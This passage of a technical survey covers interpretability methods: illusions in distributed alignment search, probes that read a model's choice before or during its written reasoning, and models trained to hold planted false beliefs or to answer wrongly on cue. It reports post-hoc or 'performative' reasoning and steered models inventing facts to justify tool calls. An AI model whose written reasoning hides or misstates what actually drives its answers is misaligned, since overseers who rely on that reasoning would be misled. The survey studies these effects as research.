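Nobody would choose $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ by hand, but an automatic search might find it. The usual search method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which automates the causal abstraction test of whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. In place of an arbitrary reversible map, DAS learns a matrix $W$, and a second matrix $D$ selects the coordinates to swap:

$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,W h_{\text{target}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

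When $W$ is a rotation and $D$ selects one coordinate, DAS learns a single direction. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $W$ to minimise the average of $-\log p(c \mid \hat h)$, so that the patched model gives $c$, the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. Because $W$ is linear, DAS avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues proved for unrestricted maps. But the loss depends only on the final answer, so a route through a dormant unit scores as well as the route the model normally uses.

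Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2 Small using the same name task as Sutter and colleagues, in which the model has to continue with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use that record to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute very little.

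They searched for the record of name order in the hidden units of that MLP and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit margin between the right name and the wrong one. If the reduction exceeds 100%, the average margin reverses.

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
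| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, one direction had a large effect although the whole activation had almost none, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. At least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's hidden activation cannot affect its output, because its 3,072 hidden units feed only 768 outputs. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything later, so the part removed was the one that the main name-choosing heads don't read. Removing it made little difference. The test sentences used new names and a new template, so DAS had not simply memorised its training examples.

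When random weights replaced the MLP's own for the patch, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on where the MLP sits in the network rather than on what it computes.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe these results as an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and call the effects discoveries about how the network represents information.

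They first apply the test to the three-unit network. The third unit's direction is $(0,0,1)$, and removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. The test therefore rejects the one unit that both sides agree carries the signal.

This objection applies only if we leave the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output reaches 5 again. But the same happens with $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because in a network with a single output, every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder, apart from its length. So the test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has many outputs.

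Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas DAS directions in their own work often reach around 85%. The logit margin can fall sharply without changing any answer. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin has roughly halved. Makelov and colleagues had defended the margin as a measure, arguing that several components usually share a task, so one that moves the margin halfway could matter in combination with others. They also ran an experiment on factual recall, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will probably fail on other facts, and that it matches only the trivial algorithm "return the other prompt's answer".

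These objections come from a disagreement about what makes an explanation faithful. Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm a faithful explanation to the extent that it predicts what the network does under the interventions performed, and they measure this with interchange-intervention accuracy. By that standard, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ represents $x$, because patching it always gives the predicted output. Makelov and colleagues think a patch should work if and only if the model's own computation uses that part of the activation to represent the concept. They admit that they have no general definition of the true explanation, and rely on several kinds of evidence about the model's inner workings.

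They also concede that the three-unit example depends on how we describe the network. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 4 and patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4, so one could say that the first two units hold two representations of $x$ whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible for GPT-2, partly because of the random weights and partly because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair.

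The appropriate standard depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control a model needs only the first. A claim that a direction is the model's belief and guides its answers needs the second, because it is about ordinary runs. The result with random weights is a strong reason not to accept a successful patch as sufficient evidence for that claim.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

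In the three-unit network, the directions $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,0,1)$ are at right angles to each other. Patching them changes the output by 4, −4 and 4, which add up to 4, the effect of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects also add up this way in real models to first order, meaning that the sum is accurate when the output responds roughly in proportion to the change in the activation.

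Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $g$ be the gradient of the logit margin, which says how much the margin rises for a small step in each direction. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves the activation by $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

$$e(d) \approx (g\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

These effects, summed over a full set of orthogonal directions, equal $g\cdot\Delta$, the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

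Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions with $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $g = (1,1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ has an effect of 1.207, because it moves the activation by about $(0.854, 0.354)$. The inputs don't differ in the second coordinate, but the patch changes it, and this affects the output. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves that coordinate back and has an effect of −0.207.

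The largest effect a single direction can have is $\tfrac12(g\cdot\Delta + \lVert g\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert)$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\Delta$, this is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole.

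DAS gets close to this maximum because its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises. In one task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In six models of up to about a billion parameters, patching only the DAS direction had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect. The patched models favoured the other review's answer far more strongly than they did when they read the other review.

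They then changed only the training objective. Starting from the same random directions, they penalised the squared difference between each patch's effect and the full effect. Across fourteen models and many tasks, the effects of the resulting directions were a median of 3.0% away from the full effect. With cross-entropy, each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full effect. Training towards a target is expected to bring the effect close to it, so the size of a learned effect partly reflects the training objective. A larger effect is therefore not in itself stronger evidence that the model uses the direction.

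The same thing happened in earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced 0.09 of the full effect, while patching the DAS direction produced 0.86. The effect of the DAS direction significantly exceeded that of the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations tested. When the directions were trained with squared error to match the whole activation's effect at each location, their effects were mostly close to it.

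Truth directions usually come from probes or differences of means, methods that don't search for a direction with a large effect. On most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, patching along the difference of means had slightly less effect than patching the whole activation. This is somewhat reassuring about experiments like Marks and Tegmark's, but Marks and Tegmark added a vector instead of swapping activations, and Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test adding vectors.

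### Comparison with the whole activation

Any report of a successful patch along a direction should include the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no search and transfers only what the model computed on another input. If patching the direction has a larger effect, the excess comes from the choice of direction. If patching the direction has an effect but patching the whole activation has none, as in GPT-2's MLP, the result is poor evidence that the model uses that location.

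Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the whole activation alone and together with another part of the sentence, because some locations matter only in combination. They also suggest repeating the patch with the later attention patterns frozen at their original values. Across all the locations they tested, freezing removed 58% of the excess, so a learned direction often works by making the model attend to a place that would otherwise get little attention.

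This comparison measures only the size of an effect. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 fails because its effect is larger than the whole activation's, although Makelov and colleagues give good evidence that the model uses it. For example, it is close to the direction to which the name-choosing heads are most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78).

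### Random and unrelated directions

Experiments that intervene along a direction should compare it with both a random direction, which controls for general damage, and a direction fitted in the same way to an unrelated property. The second control is a harder test because, like the direction being tested, it lies where activations vary. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, only the second control had a noticeable effect.

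Neither is a fair comparison for a direction found by DAS, because DAS searches for its direction. The control should be an equally hard search in a place that can't contain the right answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters and making sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to see which patches depended on them.

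One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she". For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches got most of their effect from those pathways. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the 32 directions along which activations varied most, or the direction it had found in the original model. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate would have thought DAS had found the model's representation of gender.

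DAS doesn't always work mainly through such pathways. On a grammar task where GPT-2's own signal was strong, at most 7% of successes came mainly from them, although the share was higher in the larger models. A success in the restricted search is also ambiguous in an unmodified model, because the real signal may extend beyond the directions the researchers excluded.

### Activations within their normal range

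An edit can activate parts of a network that ordinary inputs leave silent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that even a difference of means can do this. In their example, class A produces the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B produces $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. One unit in the next layer fires only if $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ is positive, which is never true of these four activations. The difference of means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class B activation gives

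$$(0,0,1,0) + (0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5) = (0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$$

The sum is now 0.5, so the unit fires, and this unit alone changes the network's answer from B to A. No ordinary input produces the fourth entry's value of −0.5. When Grant and colleagues move the activation back into the range of class A, the answer no longer changes.

Researchers should therefore report how far their edits move activations from ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues found such departures in edits made with differences of means, sparse autoencoders and DAS. Not every departure matters, since some may not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues also added a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced the departures without reducing accuracy.

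Checking only the edited activation is not enough to tell whether a patch worked properly. On the gender task, Liu and Chen found that patches that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to ordinary activations than patches that worked properly. Distance from the nearest ordinary activation identified the planted-pathway patches with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. They got better results by forcing each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

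In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary patches of any type depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was the restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% did on the grammar task when Liu and Chen excluded only a few directions. These results are compatible with the widespread excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because much of it runs through attention, which Liu and Chen's test does not cover. The test also missed at least 97% of the patches that succeeded by the wrong route when that route was a planted pathway and every neuron stayed in range.

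## Decisions read before and during written reasoning

Changing an answer by editing a direction shows that the direction can affect the output, but not when the model decides. The timing matters for models that write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. If a probe can predict the answer from activations recorded before the reasoning starts, the model may have already decided, and the reasoning may play no part in the decision, but the prediction alone does not prove either.

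The prediction could also succeed even if the model hasn't made a decision. Suppose a model is choosing between a morning and an evening flight, and a probe predicts the morning one. The model may have only a *tendency* towards the morning flight, which its reasoning could still overturn. The probe may be detecting a *forecast of the next words*, because the model is about to write "morning", perhaps in a sentence that rejects that flight. Or the model may have made a *settled decision* that the rest of its reasoning won't change.

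A probe can have a high AUROC whether it detects a tendency, a settled decision, or the text the model is about to write. To separate a tendency from a settled decision, researchers can remove or alter the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. To check whether the probe is predicting upcoming text, they can test it where the model is about to name an option it will reject.

### Predicting whether a model will use a tool

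In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL. A logistic regression probe on a single activation, taken just before the first reasoning token, predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three.

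The choice can therefore be read very early. But probes trained on activations from about 5% of the way through the reasoning did noticeably worse, and AUROC didn't return to almost 1 until the end. The early predictions matched those from the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be probe errors, but in the rest the model initially favored one option and then chose the other.

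The probe may also be detecting a property of the request, such as whether a suitable tool is available. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and the BFCL test mixes requests that no available tool fits with simple ones that a tool can handle. A probe that detected whether a suitable tool was available would therefore predict most choices well, even if the model had not yet made them.

To test whether the direction affects the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with the difference of means between runs that ended in a tool call and runs that didn't. They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the requests. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

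| Model | Requests | Tool call changed to no call | No call changed to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction for true and false answers on an unrelated logic task, where activations were about as large. This flipped no choices in any model or collection. General damage therefore can't explain the flips caused by the original direction, which must carry something relevant to tool use.

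The steering doesn't show that the choice was fixed in advance, though. The vector came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Qwen3-4B was also harder to steer with its reasoning switched off, and its flip rates on When2Call fell from 49% to 18% and from 62% to 29%. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, switching it off shouldn't make steering less effective. Part of the effect probably depends on the reasoning, although a longer text also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

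In one example of steering, a user tells Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Unsteered, the model writes that it can't play music. Steered towards tool use, it writes that the user must want the volume tool, and sets the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered reasoning and sorted the differences into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category in 58 cases where steering had produced a tool call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call.

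When the model was steered away from tools, by contrast, 18 of the 27 flipped cases on which the judges agreed mainly showed more hedging. For example, when a user requested a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model expressed uncertainty about whether the tool also needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more details.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the invented reasons as rationalisation of a choice already made. The reasons are a poor guide to the cause, which was the added vector, but the vector may also change the choice through them. If steering makes the volume tool seem relevant, the model may write that down and then act on what it has written. Researchers could test this by giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model. If the copy also calls the tool, the text is enough to produce the choice.

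### Answers readable before reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They gave yes-or-no questions to five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained specifically to reason at length. The prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and the probe was the difference of mean activations at that final colon. They shuffled which answer was labelled A and which B, so the probe had to predict "yes" or "no" rather than a letter.

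They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning, either with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
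| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms, the models rarely needed their reasoning, and the probe predicted their answers almost perfectly. Yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. Because a few altered words can overturn these answers, they are strong tendencies rather than settled decisions. Cox and colleagues similarly describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly".

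The sports task is an even clearer reason to be careful with AUROC. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe reached 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed 52% of the answers. The early activation predicted the model's answer after reasoning, even though the model often answered differently without reasoning. The ellipsis itself may have disrupted the model, but it had much less effect on the same model in the other tasks.

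Reasoning generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, where the probes were weakest. We would expect this if the models work out the answer as they write. But removing the reasoning left at least 80% of the correct answers unchanged, so the models could often reach the answer without the written reasoning, even though a linear probe at the colon couldn't read that answer reliably.

Cox and colleagues then steered along the probe's direction at every token after the prompt, and compared this with steering along random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. The probe's direction flipped more answers in every case, and the gap was largest in the biggest models. The random vectors also flipped many answers, with rates levelling off around 50%, as they would if the model were guessing between two answers.

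Some steered responses contained a false premise that supported the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others gave correct premises and then drew the wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues use these to argue that steering can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 classified responses, the judge model labeled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. That looks more like damaged reasoning, so the comparison with random vectors is better evidence than the examples.

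They note that the steering may simply have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" as it wrote its final answer, because they were still adding the vector at that point. They conclude that a direction relevant to the answer is available before the reasoning and affects the output, but they take no position on whether steering changes an early commitment. They also think the direction represents a general concept such as "implausible", rather than "my answer is no".

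The result may not carry over to models trained to reason. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the early probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had little more effect than the random vectors. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on what they write. The steering method may also partly explain the weak effect, since Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because its architecture requires a different technique.

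### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each step of a model's written reasoning, they tried to predict its final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once (forced answering), and used a separate language model (the monitor) to identify which answer, if any, the text so far indicated.

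All the questions had four options. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two datasets differed less.

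The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but the text doesn't show it. In one case, the probe assigned a probability above 90% to one definition of "New World Order" before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the options three times. However, part of the measured gap between the probe and the monitor arises because the monitor was told to give no prediction rather than guess too early.

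The model sometimes reversed a decision that the probe had predicted with high confidence. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in the answer that fits Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its written reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to the Python 3 answer.

Such changes also suggest that the reasoning is not all for show. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easy questions, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were about half as frequent when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). But Boppana and colleagues found that these moments came before shifts in the probe in some comparisons and after them in others.

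In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a sharper version of the contrast on tasks that can't be done by recall. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The accuracy of their probes stayed near 50% as the model counted and passed 90% only at the last count. An earlier decision is unlikely, because each further occurrence of the digit reverses the answer. On simpler tasks they found early signals of the answer, which they describe as a rough gist rather than a plan.

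### Why one direction was not enough

The probe that worked in *Reasoning Theater* wasn't an ordinary linear probe. An ordinary one, applied to a single token at a time, predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easy questions with 31.85% accuracy, barely above chance. An attention probe, which pools the activations of all the tokens so far, reached 87.98%. In its simplest form, it gives each token $t$ a weight $a_t$ and computes a score $s_k$ for each answer $k$:

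$$a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}}, \qquad s_k = \sum_t a_t\,(w_k\cdot h_t)$$

The vector $q$ sets how much weight each token gets, and $w_k$ scores each token for answer $k$. Suppose three tokens score 0, 6 and 0 along the direction for answer B. A linear probe on the latest token gives 0, while an attention probe that weights the tokens 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gives 4.8.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model updates its answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it at every token. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, since each $w_k$ is a direction, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the current activation's position along one fixed direction gives the current decision. The score depends on the whole text so far, so two points with the same current activation can have different scores.

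Because it pools, the probe might also work out an answer before the model does. The same kind of probe reached only 28.24% when trained on random labels, which rules out memorisation but not this possibility. Forced answering gives better evidence. When made to answer early on the easy questions, the model could already give its eventual answer, so the information was available to its own computation.

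Esakkiraja et al. and Cox et al. succeeded with single-token linear probes, but on an easier problem. They fitted a probe to one fixed position before the reasoning, whereas the linear probe for DeepSeek-R1 had to work at every position. Their labels, such as "call a tool", also meant much the same thing in every question, whereas "B" stands for a different answer in each multiple-choice question. Nobody has yet separated the effect of position from that of the labels.

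Other evidence suggests that the direction that moves a model towards an answer can be specific to the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where it had to answer directly, and recorded which ones led to the right answer. They used those activations to build a direction for each question, then turned the direct run's last activation towards it. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%. Averaging the directions within each task left accuracy at 46%, which is evidence against a single direction that works for every question in a task. The 85% isn't a fair measure of what the model knows, because the researchers used the correct answers to build the directions.

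A signal about how the reasoning is going can also be readable without being useful for steering. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters to combine numbers to reach a target, backtracking when it hit a dead end. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether it would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Steering along these directions brought no consistent gain. In one of the better results, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong.

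### When the model is about to name a rival

A further problem with probing during reasoning is that the text keeps mentioning possible answers. Just before the model writes one of these answers, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe trained to predict the final answer may therefore succeed by detecting the answer about to be written, when that is also the final answer.

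Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer. They used an artificial reasoning task with several candidate answers and kept the responses in which the model named a wrong candidate first but ended with the right answer. At the token just before the wrong candidate's name, they trained two probes of the same kind, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

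| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

These figures are accuracies. Chance is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is always wrong, which leaves fewer possibilities. For Qwen, accuracy exceeded chance by 0.732 for the next candidate and by 0.035 for the final answer. The researchers considered the 0.035 margin too small to count as a detection.

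The probe could read the final answer reliably only just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before Qwen named the answer in its conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens afterwards. One token before the name, the probe was mainly detecting a forecast of the next word, which a researcher who tested only that position could mistake for a decision.

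The probe can detect a weak signal, so its low score for the final answer isn't due to complete insensitivity. When Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's own vector to the activations at one tenth of its full strength, accuracy rose to 0.317. At one thirtieth, it was 0.249, still higher than with the model's own signal alone. The model may encode its answer in a form this probe misses, or it may not have an answer yet, since these positions come early, while it is still working through the candidates.

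Han and colleagues found the opposite in another setting. They had Qwen3-8B reason about MMLU questions and applied an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues at positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. The probe's accuracy was 0.628 above baseline for the final answer and 0.230 above baseline for the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, accuracy for the final answer was 0.402 above baseline, so a forecast of the next word can't explain the result.

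In the same experiment, the probe followed the model's choice rather than the truth. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. This is what we would expect from a detector of tendencies or decisions, but it doesn't show when the choice became final.

The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two settings, so any of them could explain the reversal. Han and colleagues tried to find the cause by testing two models on both tasks with the same method. The comparison failed because the probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably on the artificial task.

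Their causal tests were also inconclusive. They first steered Qwen3.5-4B along the direction in which its probe was most sensitive. To check the method, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer, where steering should have worked most easily, but none of 400 answers changed. They therefore drew no conclusion from the other steering results.

Han and colleagues then replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another candidate's name in the same response. The model wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This fits the idea that the model can change which candidate it discusses next without changing its conclusion. But the swap affected one token, and the model could still work out the answer from the rest of the text.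 They treat the result as exploratory.

### Finding the point of commitment without a probe

A probe can't establish on its own that a decision is settled, so some researchers first define commitment by the model's output and then test whether a probe can detect it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) places commitment at the first point where the model favours its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't switch later, because a preference that later switches is only a tendency.

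Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for such a point by cutting the reasoning after every sentence and making the model answer. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every response has a largest rise, so the evidence for a real boundary is how much that rise stands out. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence stayed high afterwards. Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. These figures cover only responses where reasoning made a clear difference, because Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning.

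They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on the answer, even when the model writes that it is checking its work. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of answers stayed the same. When they altered 20% of the numbers before it and removed everything after it, only 61% stayed the same.

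The comparison isn't quite even, because when the altered numbers came later, the model still had all the correct reasoning up to the boundary, which was enough to answer from. When they came earlier, it had no correct version to use. Altering half of the later numbers did change 28% of answers. The text after the boundary therefore adds little when unaltered, but errors in it can still mislead the model.

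A stricter definition puts commitment later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed on an arithmetic problem only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later point. Commitment then came near the end of the reasoning. Models could often answer correctly straight after the prompt but did worse when interrupted partway through. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes at several points in the reasoning to predict whether a model would act or abstain, and the decision also became readable late. The paper warns that a probe at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written.

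Cutting the reasoning short gives the best evidence so far that models settle on an answer before they finish writing, at least on some questions. This evidence comes from the model's answers, so it doesn't identify a direction that carries the decision. To test a candidate direction, researchers could change the activations along it only at the point where the model settles on an answer, let the model write the rest without interference, and check whether it keeps the new choice to the end. The steering experiments on tool calls and yes-or-no answers kept changing the activations as the model wrote, so they can't show whether it would have kept the new choice without continued steering.

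## Tests on models with planted beliefs and known lies

When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, the model may be lying, or the probe may be wrong about what the model believes. Researchers can't easily tell which with an ordinary model, because they mostly have to assume that it believes well-known facts. Some have therefore trained models to hold a chosen belief or tell a chosen lie. This gives them evidence of what the model believes that doesn't depend on the probe, although that evidence has sometimes turned out to be weaker than it looked.

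### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of twelve tasks, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "12 + 25 = 47" true and "12 + 25 = 37" false.

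The researchers trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer is also the one the model gives. A probe could therefore learn to detect either, as with the directions fitted before "opposite day". On Bob prompts the two differ. To score the probes there, Mallen and colleagues used the share of a performance gap that each one recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

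The floor is how well a probe for Bob's answers predicts the truth on Bob prompts, and the ceiling is how well a probe for correct answers does on Alice prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%. In that test, the floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to about 0.79.

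The correct answer is readable on Bob prompts even when the model doesn't need it to work out Bob's answer, so that need doesn't explain the result in general. The model has to know the real sum to apply Bob's rule for addition. But in another task, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". The same method recovered 86% of the gap on that task and 81% on addition.

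These probes kept tracking the truth in the middle layers but behaved less predictably in later ones. This may partly explain why Jayabahu's probe, which read the last layer, followed the prescribed answer instead. When CCS was trained as its inventors intended, on unlabelled examples of every kind, it recovered 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, compared with 54% when it was trained only on Alice's easy ones.

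The experiment is good evidence that a model can represent the correct answer in a decodable form while outputting a different one. It is weaker evidence about lying, because a model can learn two ways of labelling sums without representing either label as a claim about the world.

### False facts planted by training

Suppose researchers train a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then apply a probe fitted to ordinary facts. The probe should score the 450°F claim higher if it tracks what the model believes, and the 350°F claim higher if it tracks what is true.

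Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted this claim and 23 other false ones, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. In their main method, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the false claim for granted, then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried the most convincing of 20 system prompts and a technique that edits particular weights.

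The researchers measured in three ways how deeply the model held each belief. First, they tested whether it used the claim in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether it kept the claim under pressure, for example when another model argued against it for four turns. Third, they used linear probes and sparse autoencoders to check whether the model represented the claim like a true statement.

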